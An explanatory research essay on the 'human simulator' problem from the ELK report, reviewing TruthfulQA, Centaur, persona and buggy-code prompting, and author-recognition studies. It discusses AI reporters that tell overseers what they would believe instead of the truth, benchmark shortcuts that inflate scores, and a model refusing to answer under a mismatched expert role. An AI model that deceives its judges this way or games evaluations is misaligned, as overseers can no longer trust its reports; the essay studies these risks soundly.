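The last row of the table is the least clear-cut. When developers fine-tune a language model to answer questions, the same network does the predicting and the reporting, and its answers draw on its own activations. The SmartVault's reporter also shares most of its computation with the predictor. The remaining difference is that a person rating a chatbot can usually read the same text the model read, while the vault's owner cannot read the predictor's calculations. The two situations become much more alike when a chatbot has drawn a conclusion from its text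 that the rater could not.

### What pre-training could make cheap

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) starts its discussion of language models as predictors from the predictor in the ELK report. On this view, a base model corresponds to the SmartVault's predictor, and its text corresponds to the footage. GPT-3's warning about arthritis is then a predicted observation, like a predicted video of a person giving advice. Nobody had yet trained a reporter, but when developers do, they build it from a network trained entirely to predict what people write, and this could affect which reporter they get.

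The pessimistic argument is that such a network already contains a model of how people answer questions, so simulating them would require little new machinery. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a hypothetical AI that makes money for its owner and also answers the owner's questions. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should tell the owner about the expected merger. But if its work already requires predicting people, it can reuse that machinery to give the answers a person would give, whereas it may have to build new machinery to put its own conclusions into words.

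Reusing the predictor's own model of humans could make the simulator simpler than the translator. Suppose, for illustration, that a model of human answers takes 60,000 bits to describe from scratch, a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones takes 12,000, and a pointer to an existing model of humans takes 2,000. A penalty on complexity then favors the translator by 48,000 bits without reuse, but favors the simulator by 10,000 with it. The reversal requires only that the predictor contain a good model of people and that the dictionary be longer than the pointer.

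However, a model of writers is not quite a model of the judge. Text shows what people write after reading other text, but it contains much less evidence of what a particular person concludes from four minutes of camera footage. A reporter that simulates the vault's owner has to get from the footage to that conclusion, so the pointer would have to specify how to do this, along with any quirks of the owner. The existing model of writers fits much better when the judge is an ordinary person reading a transcript, so the argument is stronger for chatbots than for the vault.

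Experiments have not tested well whether models learn to simulate their judges. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which trained stronger models on the labels of weaker ones, found that the strong models copied their judges to some extent, and its results suggest that larger models may find this copying harder. This seems encouraging, but the paper lists "imitation saliency" among the ways its setup differs from the future problem. Its strong models had no special practice at predicting small language models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think and say. A fairer test would use human judges and the mistakes humans really make.

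The optimistic argument also starts from pre-training, in which a base model has to predict medical textbooks as well as advice columns. The model may therefore already have the true answer without having learned it from the judge, and may only need steering towards the right sort of author. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, found that small networks trained on equations from reliable and unreliable authors encoded both the true and the false answer. They suggest that fine-tuning may only have to change which one a model picks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives a similar explanation of how a student can outperform the model that labeled its data, which is that each has knowledge the other lacks.

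This argument works less well for the vault than for knuckles, because the experts in the training text know only what people know. An imitated expert watching the tampered footage will say that the diamond is safe. Joshi and colleagues accept a limit of this kind, since under their hypothesis a model could not extend truthfulness to contexts in which its training data contained no true statements.

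The same limit affects experiments. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the term "pretraining leakage" for the problem that a model may have seen the relevant knowledge in human text, which probably makes it easier to bring out than knowledge nobody has written down. The paper includes a small test without text. Models that had learned from unlabeled images by a method called DINO were trained on labels from AlexNet, an early and weaker image classifier. This still brought out abilities the models had never seen demonstrated, which is some evidence that the optimistic result doesn't depend on having read the answers. But people had chosen the categories that AlexNet knew, and could check any answer by looking at the picture.

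Andreas's work suggests a more ambitious version of the optimistic argument. To write in character, a model needs some way of turning a character's beliefs into words, and he argues that training on text produces one. He describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues edited a model's internal representation of a beaker so that the beaker was empty. The model then never generated an instruction to pour it out, so what it wrote depended on the state it represented. A reporter might use the same mechanism to put the predictor's conclusions into words. That would be direct translation, and the model would already have learned much of how to do it from training on text.

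Whether this is possible depends on how the predictor represents its conclusions. If it represents a theft much as it represents a character's belief that a theft has occurred, translation should be easy. If it tracks the theft only through voltages and memory states, training still has to connect these to the word "stolen," which is the original problem. Christiano and colleagues say that researchers can recognize some structures inside large language models but not many others. They think these models might think mostly in human concepts, but that some of their thinking might also be alien and have no short explanation. In the second case, they expect it to become increasingly unclear whether a model is using words to explain its own beliefs or to predict what a human would say.

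Pre-training could therefore make it easier to simulate the judge, to imitate an expert and to translate, but nobody knows how much easier in each case. All three strategies give the same answer when the judge is right. When the judge is wrong but an expert would be right, a model that imitates experts gives the same answer as a translator. A student that outperforms its judge on such questions might be doing either, and only questions that experts would also get wrong can distinguish the two.

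### From a broken mirror to the vault

Scott Alexander's essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* starts with writer imitation and moves to the reporter problem. Its first example is a language model that predicts seven years of bad luck when someone asks what happens if you break a mirror. A simpler model had answered that the mirror is broken. Alexander argues that the more advanced model made no error, because its task was to predict how the text would continue. He supposes, without having tried it, that the same model would call the belief a superstition if asked whether it was true.

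Asking the model to tell the truth might help, but Alexander notes that people tend to demand the truth when they expect a lie. If lies follow such a request more often than usual, adding it to a prompt makes a lie more likely. In the sum over authors, the request would give more weight to people with something to hide.

Alexander then introduces a trainer who marks answers right or wrong. If the trainer marks down only superstitions about mirrors and cracks in the pavement, the model might learn to dismiss every danger as superstition, even the danger of sticking a fork in an electrical socket. More varied examples would correct this, but the model might still have learned to give whatever answer would get the most votes on Quora, a question-and-answer site. Alexander then supposes that the model knows more than the trainer and the trainer gets one answer wrong. The trainer's marks are now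 consistent with the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" but not with "tell the truth".

Neither predicting text nor matching a trainer's marks is the same as telling the truth, but the later part of the argument does not depend on the mirror example. Alexander himself says that the marks would probably correct the mirror answer, since the trainer knows that the belief is a superstition. The new problem comes from the trainer's ignorance and the mistaken mark, and it would arise even for a model that had never repeated a superstition or had never read any human text. Evidence that language models repeat superstitions therefore adds little to the case for the human simulator, except by showing that they already have the model of people that the pessimistic argument depends on.

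The essay also overstates the importance of a single mistake, which gives a simulator little advantage, or none if the mistake was random.

The model that gives the most popular Quora answer deserves more attention than the essay gives it. The trainer's marks selected it, but it imitates a kind of writer rather than the trainer. If the trainer shares a popular misconception, both this model and a model that simulates the trainer will repeat it. An experiment that finds the misconception in a model's answers can tell the two apart only if the trainer also makes some mistakes that are unusual in the wider text.

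### What an experiment would need

In the worst case, a reporter that could have learned to translate what the predictor knows learns to simulate a judge instead. An experiment has to meet four conditions to bear directly on this case.

1. The training labels come from a limited judge. If there is no judge, the model has nobody to simulate, and a false answer may simply be what a typical writer would say. The judge can be a person or a weaker model, but must be ignorant of something that the trained model knows, because otherwise simulating the judge and telling the truth would amount to the same thing.

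2. There is independent evidence that the model knows better. A false answer alone could come from ignorance. Christiano and colleagues look for a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and that helps the model do its original task because it tracks that fact. A successful probe supplies only part of this evidence. The fact must also be one that people have clear words for. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes the flu to viruses while its overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air. They would not count its answers about miasma as a compelling failure, because the overseers' idea is too vague to make those answers unambiguously false.

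3. The test includes cases that the judge could not settle. Only in such cases do the two reporters give different answers. The researchers still need to know the right answers themselves, so in practice they have to use a judge who knows less than they do or withhold evidence from the judge. This makes the test easier than the real problem, since some human does know the truth and may have written it down.

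4. A truthful reporter would have fitted the training labels about as well. Suppose that a judge makes the same kind of mistake in 300 of 1,000 labels. A truthful reporter would match only 700, so ordinary training has a strong reason to produce one that repeats the mistakes. Finding such a reporter would show that the training worked as designed, and would leave open what happens when the labels favor neither reporter. The opposite result would be more informative, because a model that stayed truthful would have done so even though copying the judge's mistakes would have lowered its loss.

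## Benchmark evidence that models give typical human answers

Asking language models questions that people often get wrong is the most direct way to test whether they repeat human mistakes. TruthfulQA, by Lin and colleagues, was the first systematic test of this kind. Psychologists have since come closer to deliberately building a human simulator by training a language model on the choices people make in experiments.

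### Questions written to catch GPT-3

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin and colleagues wrote them all, aiming for questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They tried a first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and threw out the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, which they did not test on GPT-3 first.

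An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. A model could get a perfect truthfulness score by refusing every question, so Lin and colleagues also judged whether each answer was informative. For comparison, one person answered 250 of the questions, with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. 94% of this person's answers were true, and 87% were both true and informative.

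With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 20.4% of the questions. A prompt that encouraged it to be truthful raised this to 58.1%, the best result in the main tests, but nearly all of the gain came from uninformative answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

The most surprising result was that larger models did worse. Lin and colleagues tested four families of models, and in each one the largest model gave fewer true answers than the smallest:

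| Family | Parameters, smallest and largest | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million, 175 billion | 37.0%, 20.4% | 14.2%, 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million, 6 billion | 43.6%, 26.8% | 10.3%, 18.2% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million, 1.5 billion | 35.4%, 29.3% | 12.4%, 20.8% |
| UnifiedQA | 60 million, 2.8 billion | 58.0%, 54.0% | 8.0%, 19.1% |

Lin and colleagues had expected this, since a larger model should learn common misconceptions more reliably from its training text. But the last column of the table is evidence against that explanation. Small models often avoided saying anything false by saying nothing relevant. Among GPT-3's informative answers, the share that were true barely fell, from about 20% for the smallest model to 19% for the largest.

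In a second version of the test, Lin and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to a fixed set of true and false answers, instead of letting the models write freely. The largest GPT-Neo/J model still did 12% worse than the smallest, and no model did significantly better than random guessing. So larger models of that period probably did favour common falsehoods more than smaller ones, though the headline scores exaggerate the difference.

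### Imitation or odd wording

Lin and colleagues had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and it might have missed some of them for reasons unrelated to imitation, such as unusual phrasing. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. If the form of the questions had caused the errors, the models should have done badly on both versions. On the altered questions, larger models did better than smaller ones in every family.

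Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. GPT-Neo/J's scores also fell as the models got larger, as GPT-3's did, although nobody had selected the questions to make GPT-Neo/J fail. Odd wording is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors, but Lin and colleagues accept that they could not rule out subtler weaknesses related to meaning.

The selection made GPT-3 look less truthful than it was. Lin and colleagues scored each answer's truth from 0 to 1, and the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.209 on all the questions but 0.284 on the 380 chosen without using its answers. The smallest GPT-3 averaged 0.378 on those 380, so scores still fell with model size. Even so, these questions are not a neutral sample, because Lin and colleagues wrote them after seeing GPT-3 fail the others.

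Some of the false answers repeat fiction rather than misconceptions. GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, which many stories say but hardly anyone believes. A model that imitates writers could give this answer, but one that simulates an ordinary judge would say that broomsticks are for sweeping floors. Answers like this are some evidence that GPT-3 was imitating writers, as one would expect of a model trained without a judge.

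### How newer models do

The 2021 scores are out of date. The paper's appendix already reports newer models that improved with size, thanks to fine-tuning or better training text. The improvement looked slow: by a simple extrapolation, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human preferences, would have needed 10²⁰ parameters to reach just 48% on the multiple-choice test, against about 95% for a person. Actual progress was faster, as Lin and colleagues expected.

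The 2025 post *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's creators, estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a revised version of the test. Other models, including all the open ones they tried, still had room to improve. The post also reported that larger models no longer seemed to do worse, even among base models. This weakens any claim that better text prediction must bring more imitative falsehoods. A better predictor can also be better at recognizing when a text is likely to correct a misconception.

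Base models still scored well below chatbots of similar general ability, which the post attributes largely to post-training. The gap fits the idea that fine-tuning steers a model towards imitating a better-informed author, but it could also mean that developers had trained their models on questions like these.

Post-training also makes models worse at predicting what ordinary people write. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters with their fine-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. The base models assigned about as much probability to people's actual replies as to replies they generated themselves. The fine-tuned models assigned much less probability to the human replies than to their own, even though they were prompted to simulate the user. A chatbot that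 answers the knuckle question correctly has therefore also become less like the typical writer in other ways.

There is less evidence on the newest models. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI scanners, includes ten questions based on misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all ten correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each missed one, and Llama 3.3 70B missed two. All four missed the same question, which might mean that they had learned the same misconception from similar texts, or just that the question was hard. Ten questions are too few for a statistical test.

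A model can also score low because it answers in the wrong format. *TriEval* (2026) gave models 60 TruthfulQA questions and told them to reply with a single letter. Claude Haiku correctly picked the answer that CERN discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, but the test counted its response as a failure because it wrote a full sentence.

### Answers that give themselves away

Many researchers use TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test because it is cheap to grade. In the original version, each question had one true answer and four or five false ones, some of which were paraphrases of each other. If two options both mean that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, neither can be the single right answer, and a model can rule them out without knowing anything about joints. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without the question.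 (TurnTrout is the online name of the AI researcher Alex Turner.)

In response, the benchmark's creators released the revised version, which pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar length and format where possible. Nearly all models did better on the pairs than on the original lists. The creators argued that the lists should have been easier if models had been exploiting the extra options. This is fairly weak evidence, because a random guess is right half the time on a pair and at most a fifth of the time on a list. A model could have benefited from the paraphrases and still scored lower on the lists.

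The pairs also have problems. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model to pick the right answer without showing it the question. After training on half of the revised TruthfulQA, it reached 83% on the other half. They point out that a model that does see the question need not rely on cues in the answers. A high score without the question is also weaker evidence of a flaw in TruthfulQA than in most tests, because an answer such as "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" already contains the claim, and a model can reject it using facts it has learned about the world.

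*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that sees six features of an answer's form, including its length and how often it uses negation or hedging, but nothing about its meaning. The classifier still told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. According to the project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The benchmark tests misconceptions, so the correct answer is often "No," and a model can gain marks by favoring negative answers.

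The best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, lower than the classifier's. A small model, Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, got that score, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to the strongest systems. Namjoo and colleagues also note that the two figures measure different abilities.

They then removed the pairs whose answers were easiest to tell apart by style. Their classifier scored 52.2%, close to chance, on the remaining 476 of the original 790 pairs. Fourteen open models ranked roughly as before (correlation 0.915), so style does not seem to account for most of the differences between models.

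The same shortcuts can mislead researchers who study a model's internal representations. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers, much like probes, on nine language models' internal representations of TruthfulQA answers. They then wrote 131 new questions whose false answers had the negations and hedges typical of true ones. The classifier for Llama 3.2 3B got only 26.7% of these right, far below chance, so it had evidently learned much about how true answers are phrased. Training it on the cleaned set raised its accuracy to 45.0%. Four of the other eight classifiers also improved significantly.

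Contamination is harder to measure. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and newer models may have trained on its questions and answers. Namjoo and colleagues say they cannot fully separate the effects of this exposure from real ability, and their cleaned set has the same problem. Developers may also have designed post-training with such questions in mind. These possibilities make recent models' high scores hard to interpret, but they don't affect GPT-3's low scores, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 before the benchmark existed.

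### A model trained to predict people

Besides holding misconceptions, people misjudge probabilities, stick with bad choices and reason poorly about logic puzzles. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes human-like performance by language models on many kinds of cognitive tasks, but a model can perform like a person just by getting the same things right. Testing whether a model can predict people's choices, including their bad ones, is more informative.

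*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduces a model called Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 160 psychology experiments and wrote each out as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what the participant chose. In a typical experiment, someone repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and has to learn from the winnings which pays better. The dataset contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

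They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on these transcripts. They kept its original weights fixed and trained a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the model's parameters. They counted errors only on the words that recorded a participant's choice, so training optimized Centaur only to predict people's choices. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

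Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants for testing. On those participants' choices, the average loss (−log p, as before) was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialized models that psychologists designed for particular experiments. Centaur therefore typically gave about 64% probability to what a person actually chose, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialized models. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

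It also predicted people better than Llama did in some experiments unlike those in its training data. The training data included a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and Centaur had a loss of 0.51 in predicting people in a version about magic carpets, against 0.63 for Llama. On logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of training, the typical probability it gave to a person's answer was 19%, against 15% for Llama. This still leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

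Centaur seems to share at least one human weakness, a difficulty in predicting artificial agents. In one study, participants had to predict the moves of either other people or an artificial agent in simple economic games, and they found the agent harder. On the same task, Centaur predicted the people correctly 64% of the time and the agent 35% of the time.

### What the critics found

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person plays one of two slot machines fifty times, notices the other has started paying better, and switches. A rule that always predicts the same choice again will be right almost every time, but a player who follows it will never switch. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on a task like this by feeding its own choices back to it. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the same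 machine after the better rewards had moved to the other. The original Llama predicted choices less accurately but switched more convincingly. The comparison data for this task came from a simple learning model instead of real people, so it is not quite a test against human behavior.

Their other two tasks did use human data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have only one, because they have more time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task, along with an average reward of 54.1 against 52.8 for people, but different patterns of choices can earn similar total rewards. In the third task, Centaur had to sort cards by an unstated rule that sometimes changed. People sometimes keep following the old rule after a change, and Centaur did so far more often.

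Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behavior without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that matching people's outputs cannot show that a system produces them the way people do.

These objections matter a great deal to psychologists but less for the human simulator problem, because a reporter that simulates its judge only has to give the judge's answer about the diamond, by whatever process works. It also answers questions about evidence it is given, which is more like predicting a person's next choice than playing a whole game alone. The failure on the card task is more relevant because it suggests that accurate prediction on familiar experiments may not carry over to a new one. A reporter trained on easy thefts would have to predict what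 a person would conclude from a kind of footage no labeler has seen.

### How cheap a simulated person is

The theoretical argument for the human simulator depends partly on how easily training can find one. Centaur shows that this can be quite easy when a model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing. Llama came close to the specialized psychological models before any fine-tuning, and surpassed them after five days of fine-tuning on one processor. Centaur also kept its scores on ordinary machine learning benchmarks and improved on some. A network can apparently learn to predict people's mistakes without losing its own abilities, as a human simulator would need to do.

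Adding 0.15% to a model of 70 billion parameters still means roughly 105 million new parameters, so Centaur does not show that a short pointer to an existing model of humans would be enough. Training took little computation but used more than 10 million human choices, whereas a reporter might need only 10,000 labels. The argument in the ELK report depends on simulation taking fewer resources than translation, but Binz and colleagues did not train a direct translator for comparison.

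### What a score leaves open

TruthfulQA scores a false answer the same whether or not the model had information that pointed to the true one. To find out whether the model had this information, researchers would have to change the prompt, alter the training or look at the activations.

A near-human score on TruthfulQA is just as ambiguous, because we should expect it from both an honest model and a human simulator that imitates a careful judge. Someone with a web browser and two minutes per question can answer about 94% of the questions truthfully, so a reporter that simulated such a person would also score about 94%.

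Neither TruthfulQA nor Centaur fully meets any of the four conditions for a direct test:

| Condition | Base models on TruthfulQA | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Labels come from a limited judge | No, the models learned from general text | Partly, since participants' choices serve as labels |
| Independent evidence shows that the model knows better | No, the test records only answers | No, the tests measure only how well it matches people |
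| Some test cases are ones the judge could not settle | No, there is no judge, and people can look up the answers | No, the target is always what a person chose |
| A truthful reporter would fit the labels about as well | No, training favors common false answers | No, the labels include people's mistakes |

Chatbots come closer to the first condition than base models do, because human raters have judged their answers. But raters can look up whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis, and a single score can't show whether a chatbot learned an answer from the raters or from the text it was trained on earlier.

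## Prompt experiments that change the implied author

If a language model answers as the probable writer of a text would, changing the apparent writer should change the answer to the same question. Researchers have tested this by giving the model an explicit role ("you are a physicist"), by varying the quality of the text before the question and, much less often, by naming a particular source. Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so these experiments involve no judge whose labels the model could learn to predict. But they can show whether the apparent writer affects a model's answers, and sometimes reveal knowledge that was missing from its first answer.

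### Telling a model who it is

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourage users to give a chatbot a role, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, and an early experiment seemed to support this advice. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The researchers asked Vicuna which answer it would choose "if you were" a certain kind of expert. It did best as an expert in the subject of the question, worse as an expert in a neighboring subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated field. In subjects where Vicuna scored close to chance, such as high school macroeconomics, the role made little difference, presumably because a role can't bring out knowledge the model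 doesn't have.

They also had ChatGPT describe 196 kinds of car as people of different ages would, removed the cars' names, and gave the descriptions to a program that matches pictures with text. The program identified about 4% of the photographs correctly when ChatGPT played a two-year-old, and 54.9% when ChatGPT played a 20-year-old. ChatGPT could evidently have included more detail when playing the toddler, but leaving out details that toddlers don't talk about is different from giving a false answer.

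The MMLU experiment lacked a control with no role, as Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas*. Vicuna may have done better as a matching expert than it would have by default, or it may just have done worse as an unrelated one.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, included that control. They gave nine open models 2,410 MMLU questions and 162 roles, ranging from lawyer and software engineer to mother and stranger. No role did significantly better than using no role, and a few did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question produced about four more right answers per thousand questions than roles that didn't.

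Roles still affect models' answers. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found that seven models' answers varied more across 162 roles than across 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant." In the later study, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks, including TruthfulQA. On most tasks, an expert role either improved accuracy or made no significant difference. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks when it played a fairly specialized expert. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks when it played a very specialized expert, and improved on half as many.

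Telling a model even irrelevant details, such as its name or favorite color, could lower its accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. A favorite color is no evidence of how much an author knows about algebra, so models cannot be responding only to the expertise a role implies.

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Google on 498 difficult questions, with 25 attempts per question for each prompt. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, no expert role reliably improved any model. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, five expert roles improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results (the engineering role by 8.9 percentage points, for example), but no expert role significantly improved those of the other five models. When told to act as an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer, usually on the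 grounds that it lacked the expertise.

Roles that imply ignorance had a clearer but inconsistent effect. On GPQA, o4-mini did worse than its baseline when given the role of a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. But the young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points, which Basil and colleagues consider a quirk of that model. The baseline instructions called the model "a very intelligent assistant," so the expert roles were compared with a prompt that already implied a capable author.

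*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert roles lowered accuracy in all four subject groups of MMLU. On MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers, they lowered the coding score by 0.65 but raised the score for extracting information from a text by the same amount. The paper's explanation is that extra instructions interfere with recalling facts from pre-training but help with tasks that depend more on following instructions.

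Expert roles may also do so little for a simpler reason. If an assistant already answers the knuckle question as well as an expert would, an expert role can't improve the answer, but a layman's role can still make it worse. Lennart Meincke, who worked on the study with Basil, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected a lot from personas when language models first came out, but that "it matters less today." This would make sense if developers have since made the default character better informed.

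### Bugs in the preceding code

A prompt can also imply an author by showing some of the author's work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes such an experiment on Codex, a family of OpenAI models fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. The researchers chose 30 programming problems and wrote a solution to each that contained a subtle bug. They then had Codex solve 158 problems. Before each one, they placed three solved examples with correct code, three with buggy code, or no examples. The examples never included the problem being solved.

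Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. In some runs, the researchers added a comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. This helped a little but did not close the gap.

Writer imitation predicts this result, because a programmer who has just made three mistakes will probably make another. The paper argues that Codex is better described as trying to continue the prompt than as trying to help the user, and that confused code should therefore lead to more confused code, whatever the model is capable of.

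Another explanation is that the model performs worse on any unusual input. The researchers considered this unlikely to be a large factor because GitHub contains plenty of poor code. They had also chosen common bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, which often produce a wrong answer without an error message. This is a reasonable reply, though the experiment doesn't rule out some effect from unusual input.

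The trend with size is consistent with larger models being better at spotting subtle bugs and inferring what sort of code comes next. But part of the trend may arise because a small model that solves few problems after good examples cannot do much worse after bad ones.

Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so by default it apparently wasn't imitating the best programmer it could. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one between buggy and correct code, because any examples also show the model what a solution should look like.

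Two later studies are related to the Codex experiment but don't repeat it. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models had to continue a partly written program that contained a potential bug. Their solutions passed the tests less than 5% of the time, less often than when they started from scratch. This is weaker evidence of writer imitation because the suspicious code is part of the solution, so a model that continues it competently without spotting the problem will still fail the tests. In the Codex experiment, the bugs were in other programs, and Codex was free to write a correct one.

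*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) raises another possibility, that the model may have memorized the bug. Code on the internet often exists in both a buggy and a corrected version, and a model that had memorized the buggy one would reproduce the bug without inferring anything about who wrote the prompt.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Codex experiment on the leading models of 2026. Developers now train coding assistants extensively to produce working programs, so the gap may have shrunk. The larger size of current models is not enough reason to extend the 2021 trend to them.

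### Recognizing a particular writer

Whether or not the Codex effect persists, current models are better than earlier ones at identifying who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model they tested, identified the author of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews and the reviewers' identities had never been public, so the model could not have memorized the answers.

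It depends heavily on whether the model has read the writer before. Desai and colleagues separately asked each model to rate, from 0 to 3, how familiar it was with a name. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. They also tested it on 442 Reddit comments from 216 accounts, with different amounts of reasoning before the answer:

| Fable 5.2's familiarity with the account | Correct with least reasoning | Correct with most reasoning |
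|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The models use more than the topic to identify an author. For 34 recent research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 76% of the time from the full text, but only 12% of the time when it had five keywords and had to guess who worked on the subject. Judging by their explanations, the models used both style and content. Fable 5.2 recognized a story by Joyce Carol Oates from its clipped sentences and subject matter.

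In terms of the sum over authors, a model can estimate very accurately who is writing, but that doesn't imply that its answers drop to that writer's level. A teacher can recognize a pupil's handwriting without making the pupil's spelling mistakes. Desai and colleagues asked the models to identify the writer, a question with a right answer, and never tested whether a model answers other questions less accurately after reading a text by someone ill-informed.

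One experiment tested whether a name alone is enough for an imitation. Opus 5.5 received a Reddit username and the name of a forum, wrote two comments in that user's style, and then tried to identify the author of each. It recognized at least one of its own imitations for 45% of the accounts that it both called familiar and had recognized from real comments, and for none of the accounts that it neither called familiar nor had recognized. But a model may pick up on features of its own imitations that no human reader would notice, and the test measured only resemblance, not whether the comments were true.

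There is little direct evidence on the effect of naming a source. Salewski and colleagues mention that Lin and colleagues used a fictional "Professor Smith" to get more truthful answers, but the title "Professor" accounts for at least part of that effect, as an explicit role would. A better test would attribute the same question to a medical journal in one prompt and to a gossip magazine in another, then compare how often the model answers correctly.

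### Playing someone who knows less

Teachers and researchers increasingly want language models to stand in for people with limited knowledge, for instance to try out a lesson before using it on real pupils. This has turned out to be quite hard, because assistants don't readily answer at the level of the person they are playing.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had reading test results from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They told six models to answer the same questions as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would and added that the student might not always answer correctly. The models answered almost everything correctly. In the table below, the distance measures how much the spread of individual scores differs from that of real pupils, with 0 meaning no difference:

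| Who took the test | Average score | Distance from real pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Real pupils | 68.7% | n/a |
| A second group of real pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

By this measure, random guessing resembles the pupils more than any of the models do. Each company's stronger model was also its less realistic one. Writing the instructions in Norwegian made no real difference. Basil and colleagues found that giving a model a childish role can lower its score, but a model that scores lower doesn't necessarily answer like a child.

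Real beginners also tend to repeat their mistakes, because they lack the knowledge to notice them. *BEAGLE* (2026) found that ordinary language models playing novices repeated the same type of error in 7.8% of runs, compared with 86.2% for a purpose-built simulator. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that models playing students with a particular misconception dropped it at any hint of correction and worked out the answer from their own knowledge.

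A simulated student should stay within what a real one could know at that moment, but the model behind it has learned far more and cannot easily separate out what the student wouldn't know. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026), which examined 3,339 remarks by simulated pupils in conversation with human teachers, uses the term competence leakage.

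The problem also occurs outside schoolwork. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), models played survey respondents and rated items. Even when the prompt stated that a respondent had never heard of an item, the model's own familiarity with it influenced the rating.

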